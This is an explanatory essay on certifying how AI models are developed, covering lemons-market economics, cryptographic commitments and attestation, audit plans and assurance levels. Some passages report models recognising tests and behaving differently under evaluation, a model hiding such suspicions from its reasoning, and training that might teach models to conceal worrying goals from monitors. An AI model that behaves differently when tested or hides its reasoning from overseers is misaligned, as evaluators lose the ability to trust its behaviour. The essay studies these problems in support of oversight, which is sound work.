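# Certifying how AI systems are developed: verifiable process certificates and the market for AI safety assurance

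## What a process certificate is and what problem it is meant to solve

Developers of AI models choose what data to train on, which behaviour to reward, how much testing to do and whether to act on a bad result. Customers can see hardly any of these choices in the finished product, which is a very large file of numbers (the model's weights) plus the software that runs it. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a proposal for signed records of training, starts from the observation that users rarely learn where, how or on what data a developer trained a model. Regulators rarely learn this either. A careful developer and a careless one can therefore sell products that look alike and describe them in the same words.

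A process certificate is meant to fix this. It is a statement that a developer built an AI system in a specified way. Either a third party issues it, or outsiders can check it without trusting the developer.

A hypothetical company, Firm D, sells a language model to hospitals. It removed patient records from its training data, kept its safety test questions out of training, and delayed a release by six weeks because of a bad test result. Its competitor took none of these precautions but has nearly the same brochure. Firm D would like to charge more for its precautions, and the hospitals would like to know which company took them.

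### Lemons and odometers

*The Market for "Lemons"* (George Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of such markets, using the example of used cars. The owner knows whether the car is any good but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Akerlof's numerical version follows, with dollars in place of his abstract units.

Suppose that owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $20,000, spread evenly, and that buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The cars on offer are then worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the better cars leave the market, and the average car still on offer is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At any price *p*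 up to $20,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is always less than *p*. Above $20,000 every owner will sell, but the average car is still worth only $15,000 to a buyer, so no car sells at any price. The average loss is $5,000 a car, the difference between the average car's value to its owner ($10,000) and to a buyer ($15,000).

Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to picture, and he did not claim that the example was realistic. Whether the market collapses completely depends on the numbers, but the pressure runs in the same direction in AI, where it affects how careful developers choose to be. Suppose a hospital group would pay $10 million for a carefully made model and $6 million for a careless one, and that careful development costs $7 million and careless development $5 million. If half the developers are careful and buyers cannot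 tell which half, they will pay about $8 million. A careful developer then earns $1 million and a careless one $3 million. Firm D would earn more by cutting corners, and as other developers do so, the price falls towards $6 million, at which careful development loses money. A certificate would bring back the $10 million price for Firm D only if careless developers could not get one, and it would then be worth having at any cost below $2 million.

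Akerlof lists remedies other than certificates, such as guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere. Both are weaker when the customer cares about how an AI system was developed. A customer can only retaliate after finding out what he bought, and Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, class the way a product was made as a "Potemkin attribute", which outsiders cannot identify without inside information. Bias, by contrast, tends to show up after enough observations. Legal liability, which is similar to a guarantee, pays out after the harm, and Cihon and colleagues think it is a poor fit for uses where the first harm could be catastrophic.

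The best-known analogy for the alternative comes from Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which compares today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers. In their account, buyers held back until odometers let sellers prove how far a car had been driven, and then the market thrived. The analogy is good, but the history is slightly wrong. The essay they link to for it, Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen's *End Asymmetric Information* (Cato Unbound, 2015), dates the odometer's arrival on almost all cars to 1925, some 45 years before Akerlof wrote about "lemons", so the used-car market he described already had odometers.

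Tabarrok and Cowen still rank the odometer as perhaps the most important of the early fixes, and that seems fair. But it measures only distance, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether anyone changed the oil. Sellers can also wind it back. Joshua Gans, replying in Cato Unbound's *It's Not the End of Regulation* (2015), asked whether better information about cars really leaves no role for government sanctions against tampering. Anyone who designs a similar instrument for AI should probably also plan penalties for tampering with it.

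### Four statements about one model

Firm D could show a hospital four different documents, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Document | What it is about | What Firm D's version might contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product test | How the finished model behaves | The model gave unsafe dosage advice on 3 of 5,000 questions | Behaviour outside the test, and its causes |
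| Company-wide certificate | How the company works in general | Firm D has a procedure for screening training data | Whether staff followed it for this model |
| Developer's own declaration | Whatever the developer chooses | Firm D's summary of its training data | Whether the summary is true |
| Process certificate | How the developer made this model | Firm D screened this model's training data for patient records by a stated method | Whether the screening made the model safer |

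The declaration is the most common of these and the weakest. It is usually a model card, a short document in which the developer describes a model's data, uses and limits. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes signed records of AI systems, classes model cards as descriptive only, with no signature, version control or integrity check. TAIBOM is a competing proposal, but a neutral assessment would be much the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates developers' self-reported test results as giving very little confidence on their own.

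Cihon and colleagues graded each type of certificate they found on how well its label matches the facts. They rated self-certification of AI systems low because of the conflict of interest, and third-party certification of whole organisations high because auditors have long experience with it. Third-party certification of AI systems is rated "high" in their table but "medium" in their text, which suggests the grades are rough.

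### Who takes part

The **developer** applies for the certificate and controls most of the evidence. The **certifier** examines that evidence and issues the certificate. A **licensing authority**, usually a government body, decides who may act as a certifier. The **relying party** is anyone who acts on the result, such as a hospital, an insurer, a court, a regulator, or a rival developer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists among its motivating questions how one developer can verify that its competitors follow good practice and do not cut corners to get ahead.

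Some schemes split the certifier's job between one body that does the assessment and another that issues the certificate. Others have no licensing authority, so the relying party has to judge the certifier for itself. A private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems is usually called an independent verification organization (IVO).

"Licensing" has a second meaning in this field, which causes some confusion. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), uses the word for compulsory certification of a model before release. Commenters told the agency that such a rule would favour large established companies over new ones. Licensing a certifier is a much smaller intervention, and a country could do it while leaving certificates voluntary.

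### Two senses of "verifiable"

When people call a claim about AI development verifiable, they may mean that a trusted person can inspect the process. In that case, the certifier's staff visit Firm D, read its logs, interview its engineers and sign a report, and the hospital relies on the staff's competence and honesty. People may instead mean that anyone can check the claim by running a calculation on a digital signature or a mathematical proof, without trusting Firm D or an inspector.

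Brundage and colleagues use "verifiable" loosely. They define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments, and they explicitly distinguish this from mathematical proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the word more strictly, and includes a scheme in which a developer's own chips sign a certificate that specific code and data produced a given model.

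Public checking relies on two devices. The simpler is a **commitment**. Firm D runs its training data through a standard function that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. An outsider cannot recover the data from the string. But if Firm D later gives an inspector an altered version of the data, that version will produce a different string. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) proposes using commitments this way, so that a later check can establish whether the developer has supplied the true data from the original computation.

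A commitment fixes what the data were, but it isn't evidence that Firm D used them for training. The developer also needs an **attestation**, a digitally signed record that a stated computation ran on stated inputs in a stated environment. The signing key sits in an isolated part of a chip, which is meant to stop even Firm D's own staff from getting it. When commitments and attestation are used together, the chip can sign a record that the training program with fingerprint A ran on data with fingerprint B and produced weights with fingerprint C. The hospital, or somebody acting for it, then checks that the model it is using has fingerprint C. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in mid-2025 that this matching of the trained, tested and deployed model was one to four years from being ready.

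Public checking is the stronger kind of evidence for narrow facts, and it also protects secrets better. Harack points out that all parties can examine every byte of a piece of code to check that it passes on only the result, whereas nobody can examine a human inspector's memory that way. But the hospital now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Harack thinks current protected chips are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them against a determined great power. A signature also cannot show whether Firm D's filter for patient records was any good or whether a manager ignored a warning, so someone has to go and ask. A useful certificate will often need both kinds of checking, and it should be clear which kind supports each part.

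### Why certify the process at all

Testing the finished model is simpler, and it bears directly on what most customers care about, but a test only samples behaviour. Suppose Firm D's model answers 10,000 test questions without a failure. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million questions a day. This bound also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask.

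Testing also assumes that the model behaves the same in a test as in any other conversation. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that a machine-learning model may not behave in the field as it did under test. The problem is worse if the model can recognise a test, because its good answers are then evidence only of how it behaves when tested. Asking more questions of the same kind would not solve this.

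Other gaps are more ordinary. Ammann and Dalrymple note that outsiders often cannot be confident that a published result belongs to the model on sale, or that nobody altered the model afterwards. A developer who knows the questions in advance can also train the model to pass them. A process certificate can close some of these gaps in knowledge about process. If a certifier confirms that Firm D kept the test questions out of the training data, and that the tested weights are the deployed weights, the hospital has more reason to believe the test result. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power already combine evidence this way. Brundage and colleagues describe a format in which an engineer supports a claim of safety with evidence from the design, the development process, past experience and testing.

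The main doubt about process certificates is that a careful process may not produce a safe system. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling, where an applicant meets every criterion but the criteria fail to achieve what their designers wanted. Their example is a rule that developers must train on a particular demographically diverse dataset, which could hold systems back once better datasets appear.

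The record of older certification schemes is mildly encouraging. Studies of ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, found that certified firms were more likely to have the required practices in place, and that firms with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations, and well-run firms may be more likely to apply for certification. People could also check whether the environmental practices worked, because inspectors can measure a factory's emissions. There is much less evidence linking particular training practices to safe behaviour in advanced AI models.

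This doubt affects some claims more than others. Some relying parties want to know about the process itself. A publisher, for example, may want to know whether a developer trained on its books, and *AIBoMGen* traces part of the demand for training records to such copyright disputes. The hospital is in a harder position because it wants a safe model. If it reads "screened by the stated method" as "safe", it has drawn a conclusion that nobody certified.

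### Where the idea comes from

When Brundage and 58 colleagues wrote their 2020 report, AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone followed them. Brundage and colleagues observed that airline passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. Their ten recommendations included a task force on third-party auditing, requirements for audit trails in safety-critical uses, and security features in AI chips. They did not propose a process certificate, but their recommendations cover most of what one needs.

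A year later, Cihon and colleagues identified seven AI certification programmes and proposals by searching the internet, asking colleagues and interviewing programme representatives. Five were schemes from the European Commission, the engineering body IEEE, Malta, Australia's Chief Scientist and a group of Danish organisations, and two were courses that certify individuals. Several took some account of how developers work, but none certified the development process itself. Malta's, for instance, required applicants to describe their development and maintenance processes, though nobody had yet applied. The sample was small, and Cihon and colleagues did not claim it was complete, but they saw the omission as a gap. They hoped that early work on a management standard for AI at ISO, the international standards body, might fill it. ISO published that standard in 2023 as ISO/IEC 42001. It covers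 how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate based on it is company-wide in the terms used here.

The technical side has moved further. In 2020, the specialised chips that train AI models lacked secure enclaves, but Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing. A demonstration in the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* used security hardware to bind the inputs of a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model) to its outputs. Meanwhile, researchers have drawn up plans for auditing the leading developers, and in 2026 lawmakers considered who should be allowed to issue the audit results.

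## Writing a claim that can be certified

Before anyone can issue a certificate, someone has to write the claim it certifies. A certifier could not sign "we developed this model safely", the claim Firm D's marketing department would like, because no evidence about Firm D would settle whether it is true. Two competent engineers with the same logs could disagree about what "safely" requires and whether "developed" includes the experiments Firm D abandoned.

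Developers already publish broad statements of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, quotes Anthropic's judgement that the risk of serious harm from misaligned (roughly, unintended and harmful) actions by its model Claude Mythos Preview is "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to the AI safety group Redwood Research, Anthropic also concluded that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". A statement about unknown propensities seems hard to check. Both judgements may be sensible, but a certifier who endorsed them would only be adding another opinion.

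If a narrower claim is wrong, someone can at least correct it. For example, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic amended a passage about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, to clarify that the testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. A certificate should get this sort of detail right before anyone relies on it.

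### Firm D's five claims

Firm D's engineers replace the slogan with five statements. The third mentions checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The fourth concerns reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. An automated grader, often another AI model, gives many of the scores. Many models write out their reasoning ("chain of thought") before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour.

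| Firm D's claim | Evidence that would settle it | What it leaves out | How closely it bears on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations | Signed readings from every chip that took part | Training that another company did on a model Firm D started from | Loosely, since computing power is a rough guide to capability |
| 2. Firm D trained only on the 14 datasets it lists | Data fingerprints tied to the final weights, and an account of every training run | What the datasets contain | Closely for privacy and copyright, loosely for behaviour |
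| 3. Named tests for dangerous capabilities ran at four checkpoints | Test logs tied to each checkpoint's fingerprint | The results, and what Firm D did about them | Moderately, and more so if the claim includes the results |
| 4. Automated graders did not see the model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning | Records of exactly what each grader received | Other ways for the reasoning to become misleading | It depends how far Firm D relies on reading the reasoning |
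| 5. The deployed weights are the audited weights | Matching fingerprints | The instructions, filters and tools around the weights | Not at all alone, but the other four are of little use without it |

Although Claim 1 is only a number, it has to state whether the count of operations includes any earlier training by another company. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number in the model) per token (fragment of text). A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under Firm D's limit. If Firm D had instead downloaded another company's 70-billion-parameter model and trained it further on 20 billion tokens, it could leave out the earlier training and report 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, 750 times fewer, for a model that might be just as capable.

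The count also has to include every chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would sign measurements of their own activity. It warns that a developer could still spread the work over several data centres, or report selectively unless auditors know which chips belonged to the training cluster. Regulators could use such measurements to enforce reporting thresholds, like the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked. Such a threshold identifies models that might be dangerous, but falling below it doesn't show that a developer was careful, because the model may simply be weak.

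The word "only" makes claim 2 difficult to certify. Firm D can show a certifier that it used the 14 datasets, but to show that it used nothing else, it must account for everything that went into the model. O'Gara and colleagues list dataset checks as an open research question for large training runs, because developers divide the work so that only some of the chips handle the input data. The list can also be accurate but uninformative. If one of the 14 entries is "web pages, 2025", the hospital learns very little about whether the data includes patient records. If an older AI model wrote some of the training text, the entry should name that model, since its faults may carry over to the new one.

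Claim 3 would still be true if Firm D had run every test, got alarming results and released the model the next day. Firm D actually delayed the release by six weeks, so it has good reason to want a stronger claim that includes the results and its response. The choice of tests matters too, because a certificate that names last year's tests could be accurate even if the model fails this year's. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, arguing that tests should resemble real use in the mix and length of their tasks.

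Claim 5 can fail even when Firm D has done nothing wrong. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a different fingerprint from the original. Firm D must either submit the compressed version for audit or state in the claim which conversions it allows and how the certifier can reproduce them.

### What developers say they do

Public statements close to claim 3 are easy to find. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it reported evaluations in three categories (biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and said neither model had reached its "High" threshold in any of them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming and a trial of whether the model helps people with virology protocols, among other tests.

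Scope matters in these statements as much as in Firm D's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes risk assessment for models deployed externally, and for internal models only in some cases. The failures with the long-running model happened in internal use.

Claim 4 has a more instructive history. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the written reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes. The older Opus 4 was also trained this way, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid the practice.

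Redwood praised OpenAI in the same post for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a detector, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made the mistake too. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mistake affected 1.5% of attempts at training tasks, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. So a well-informed outsider had guessed wrong about OpenAI, and both companies had missed errors in their own training runs. If either company had signed claim 4 in good faith before checking its runs, the certificate would have been false.

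This history is also relevant to how Firm D should word the claim. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of the scoring system's input would probably have caught the 8% error, provided the inspector knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this, because the chance that none of 100 random episodes contains an error that common is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But the smaller error affected fewer than 1 sample in 10,000, so a check of 100 would miss it about 99% of the time.

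A certifier that checks only a sample of episodes cannot support the word "never". If it checks 3,000 random episodes and finds none in which graders saw the reasoning, Firm D can say with 95% confidence that they saw it in fewer than 0.1% of episodes. To claim more, Firm D would have to build its software so that the reasoning cannot reach a grader, and have someone check the software. A percentage alone is not quite enough. Redwood notes that even the very small error could have affected behaviour because it fell near the end of training.

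### Two gaps

The history of claim 4 illustrates both ways Cihon and colleagues think a certification scheme can fail. The first is what they call symbol-substance decoupling, where the certificate does not match what the developer did. This includes false positives, where a developer gets a certificate without meeting the criteria, and false negatives, where a developer meets the criteria but isn't certified.

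A firm sometimes adopts part of a standard in earnest and part of it for show because its staff disagree about whether the criteria matter, not because it is dishonest. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments, independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. They add that the assessment should not be so burdensome that it deters developers who would pass.

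The second gap, means-ends decoupling, is between the practice and its intended effect. Even if Firm D did keep the reasoning away from its graders, this may not have kept the reasoning honest, which was meant to let people who monitor the model trust it. Some developers depend on monitoring the reasoning more than others. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was expanding such monitoring, whereas Anthropic did not rely on it much in its risk report, according to Redwood Research.

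Even a developer that follows the rule may not get honest reasoning. Redwood Research points out that training a model on its final answers alone can change how it reasons, and a model that learns from an older model's output may inherit that model's misleading habits. Redwood thinks both could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental exposure did.

Conversely, breaking the rule may do little harm. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of how well people can monitor the model stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer said these findings removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused, and put the chance that the training had taught the models not to mention worrying goals at perhaps 3%. Claim 4 is worth certifying, but a hospital should not treat it as a measure of the model's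 honesty.

Cihon and colleagues trace the second gap to criteria written without considering the whole problem. A narrow rule can cause problems elsewhere, as when a performance standard leads developers to use more computing power and therefore more energy. Claim 1 has the same weakness, because a cap on training gives Firm D a reason to start from somebody else's large model. A rigid rule can also stop a developer from using a better method. Cihon and colleagues propose relying less on fixed rules and more on changing the developer's internal culture.

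Unfortunately, this remedy for the second gap tends to widen the first, because a certifier can check a fingerprint much more reliably than a culture. Cihon and colleagues found the same tension in the Danish labelling scheme. They thought its broad scope would encourage developers to consider the whole problem, but might make compliance harder to achieve and to explain to outsiders. They also suggest having experts revise the criteria regularly, and this would reduce the tension but probably not remove it.

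### What a proof proves

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes a method for turning a written condition into an equation, so that someone can prove the condition holds without revealing the private data behind it. Gabbay intends the method for the actions of AI agents, such as approving an invoice, but the mathematics would also work for claims about training.

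In his scheme zero stands for "true" and any positive number for "false". Suppose that Firm D used one dataset, whose fingerprint is the number *d*, and that its list contains two datasets with fingerprints *L*₁ and *L*₂. Suppose also that *g* is the number of training episodes in which a grader received the model's reasoning. The condition "the dataset is on the list, and no grader saw the reasoning" becomes

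(*d* − *L*₁)² × (*d* − *L*₂)² + *g*² = 0.

The product is zero only if *d* matches one of the listed fingerprints, and *g*² is zero only if *g* is. Neither part can be negative, so the sum is zero only when both conditions hold. Firm D can then attach a short cryptographic proof that it has values of *d* and *g* which satisfy the equation.

The hospital would know that the equation holds, subject to the usual cryptographic assumptions. It would not know whether dataset *L*₁ is full of patient records or whether *g* is right. Software did the counting, and if it overlooked one type of grader, *g* could be zero and the proof would still succeed. As Gabbay acknowledges, the proof shows that the encoded condition holds, but not that anyone chose the condition wisely or that the software translating it into equations is free of bugs. He calls the difference between the encoded condition and what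 people need the specification gap, and thinks that mathematics alone cannot close it.

A failed check also doesn't prove that the claim is false. Gabbay gives the example of a record that correctly states that 2² = 4 but fails his check because it omits the intermediate step 2¹ = 2. Similarly, Firm D might have withheld the reasoning from its graders and then lost the logs. It should not get a certificate in that case, but it would not have broken its own rule.

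### Testing the process in simulated worlds

All five claims describe steps that people hope will lead to a safe model. In his talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes testing whether the steps work. He uses "process" to mean the code that a developer runs to produce a trained model, rather than the resulting weights.

The developer builds many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated people and a small program that defines failure, which could range from unfair decisions to an AI takeover. The developer then runs the whole training process from scratch in each environment, releases the resulting model there and observes what happens. This has a considerable advantage over real-world testing because a simulation can continue through a disaster without harming real people.

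Kalai did not go through the theorem in his talk, but a simple version works as follows. Let ε be the chance that the process produces a failing model in an environment drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent environments is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1% and *n* is 300, this is about 5%, so 300 runs without a failure would give the developer 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs, each a complete training run. Kalai concedes that the proposal is expensive. Firm D would presumably have to use much smaller models and then argue that they are a good guide to the large one.

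The guarantee covers only new environments from the same source. Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove similar results for ordinary machine learning in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*. Their example is a program that learns road signs from images of Florida, Wyoming and Alabama and then has to read signs in a state it has never seen. It can do well if all the states come from one underlying distribution, but they do not expect it to recognise a yield sign if its training images included nothing like one.

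Kalai treats the real world as the unseen state and acknowledges that it has to be a plausible draw from the simulations. Nobody knows how to check this. If one team writes all 300 environments, all of them will omit whatever the team overlooked, and the runs will be much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

The usual worry about simulations is that the model will notice it is in one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses an agent that is deployed only if it behaves well in every simulated round. If the agent cannot tell simulation from reality and behaves badly with some fixed probability in each round, its chance of escaping notice shrinks exponentially as rounds are added. Current models often suspect they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos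 Preview suspected a test without writing so in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers accept that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Kalai's design partly addresses this. His models learn everything inside the simulated world, so a model that behaved well until release and badly afterwards would do so in the simulation, where the developer could see it. But a model trained on real text, which includes a great deal of discussion of AI testing, might not turn out like the ones trained on synthetic text.

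The developer must also not keep adjusting the process until it passes. A process with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure, so a developer who tries 20 such processes, each on fresh environments, has about a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The certificate must also cover the whole training process. Kalai does not discuss later training, but if Firm D fine-tunes the model on hospital records after the simulated runs, the guarantee no longer applies unless the simulations included that step.

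There was no paper on the proposal when Kalai gave the talk, and nobody could certify Firm D this way from the talk alone. The idea is still useful, because "no failures in 300 environments drawn from a published collection" is a claim that can be false, and it has more to do with safety than a count of operations does.

### Narrow claims and broad ones

The hospital wants to know whether the model will harm a patient, and none of the five claims establishes that. It might pay $4 million more for a carefully made model, but it is unlikely to pay that for a matching fingerprint. So Firm D will be tempted to print its narrow claims under a broad heading, such as "Certified Safe Development", and let readers infer more than the claims establish.

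Safety engineers connect the two more honestly with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. When Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024, its researchers thought a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. They doubted that anyone could mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world, and hoped at best to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

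Firm D might want to argue, for example, that its model cannot give useful help to someone making a pathogen. Claim 3, with the results included, would establish that the final checkpoint failed the relevant tests. Claim 5 would establish that the hospital has the audited weights, provided the audit covered that same checkpoint. The argument also assumes that the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it, which cannot be established from logs. A biologist or a testing specialist can give an opinion on that, and should sign it separately from the certifier so that the hospital can tell the checked facts from the expert judgement. The certificate should also include the table's column on what each claim leaves out, in the same size of type as the claims.

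## Gathering evidence by inspection

Someone now has to check Firm D's five claims. The traditional method is inspection, and every certificate Firm D could buy today relies at least partly on it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for inspecting AI developers. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, now works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose staff work on standards for such audits. The plan is for "frontier" developers, those whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Firm D may not be one of them, but an inspector would do much the same work there.

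### How an inspection runs

Firm D and the certifier first agree on the scope, including which model, claims and months the certifier will examine and what it will leave out. Firm D will usually prefer a narrow scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen it when they find something unexpected, because a narrow scope lets a company satisfy the wording of its commitments but not their purpose. They also suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, as scientists do when they pre-register an experiment.

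The certifier then needs access. Firm D will worry about its trade secrets, so the inspectors may have to work on its premises or on laptops it supplies. Companies already handle this problem in mergers, where a "clean team" reads the other side's confidential papers and stays out of commercial decisions. The inspectors also have to keep their test questions secret from Firm D. If Firm D withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the inspectors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

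The inspectors next examine the records, such as training logs, incident reports and the minutes of the meeting at which Firm D delayed its release. For claim 2 (that Firm D used only the 14 listed datasets), they need a list of every training run, but Firm D wrote that list. An inspector who picks 40 of 400 listed runs at random has a 10% chance of picking the one that used patient records, but she can't pick it if Firm D left it off the list.

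Computing bills are a partial remedy. Suppose that Firm D paid for 4.8 million chip-hours and its logged runs account for 4.7 million. Failed runs and idle chips probably explain the missing 100,000 hours, which are only 2% of the total. But if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those hours could supply 1.4 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on an extra 20 billion tokens about 17 times. The inspector should therefore ask about them.

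Interviews show how the company makes decisions in practice. Firm D's policy may require a safety manager to approve each release, but only the staff can say whether she has ever refused and what happened next. The inspectors should choose whom they interview, since a developer is unlikely to put forward employees who are critical of it.

The inspectors also repeat some of Firm D's tests. Suppose Firm D ran 50 tests and misreported five. If the inspectors repeat five tests chosen at random, they have a 58% chance of missing all the misreported ones. If they repeat 20, the chance falls to 7%, but they do four times the work. If all the results match, that shows only that Firm D reported its tests honestly.

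Finally, the inspectors write a report. Brundage and colleagues want it to state the scope, the exclusions and the reasons for them (including any refusal of access), the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommended repairs. Firm D may correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections are recorded. Firm D's board gets the full report, and the hospital gets a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

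### The whole company or one model

Brundage and colleagues organise their plan around eight principles. Auditors should cover all the main risks, examine the company as a whole, state how much assurance they offer, get deep but secure access, keep monitoring after the first visit, be independent experts, follow a rigorous method and report clearly.

The risks fall into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked these groups against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The groups covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm.

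To keep audits independent, they want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit and to observe a waiting period when moving between a developer and an audit firm. They match the frequency of checks to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year and its training runs and releases as they happen, while software monitors the live product's behaviour continuously.

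The principle of auditing the whole company fits process certificates least well, because each certificate covers only one model. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, inspectors could approve Firm D's hospital model while a riskier internal model, with access to more of the company's systems, is outside their scope. Someone could loosen a filter the week after the inspectors leave. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat might still help with them when running a long chain of software tools. Firm D might also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

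How much this matters depends on the relying party. A hospital uses one model, so it learns more of what it needs from a certificate about that model than a regulator would. But the hospital also cares how Firm D stores its weights and who can change its filters, and a certificate on training alone would cover neither.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers don't treat every audit as equally thorough. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

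| Level | Time | Access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an ordinary software connection, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
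| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; computing records; safety cases; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools or chips; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
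| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; several separate audit teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The big step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on direct evidence, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. So an AAL-2 report protects a hospital reasonably well against a careless developer, but not much against a dishonest one. Financial auditors have struggled for years with an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit to mean there was no fraud, while auditors promise less than that. People would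 probably misread an AAL-2 label on a hospital brochure in the same way.

AAL-4 is for very suspicious readers in high-stakes cases, who would not be satisfied even by AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between the United States and China. The methods they list include breaking open samples of chips to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power.

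They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The report also describes AAL-4 as infeasible today, so these dates are best read as the earliest conceivable ones.

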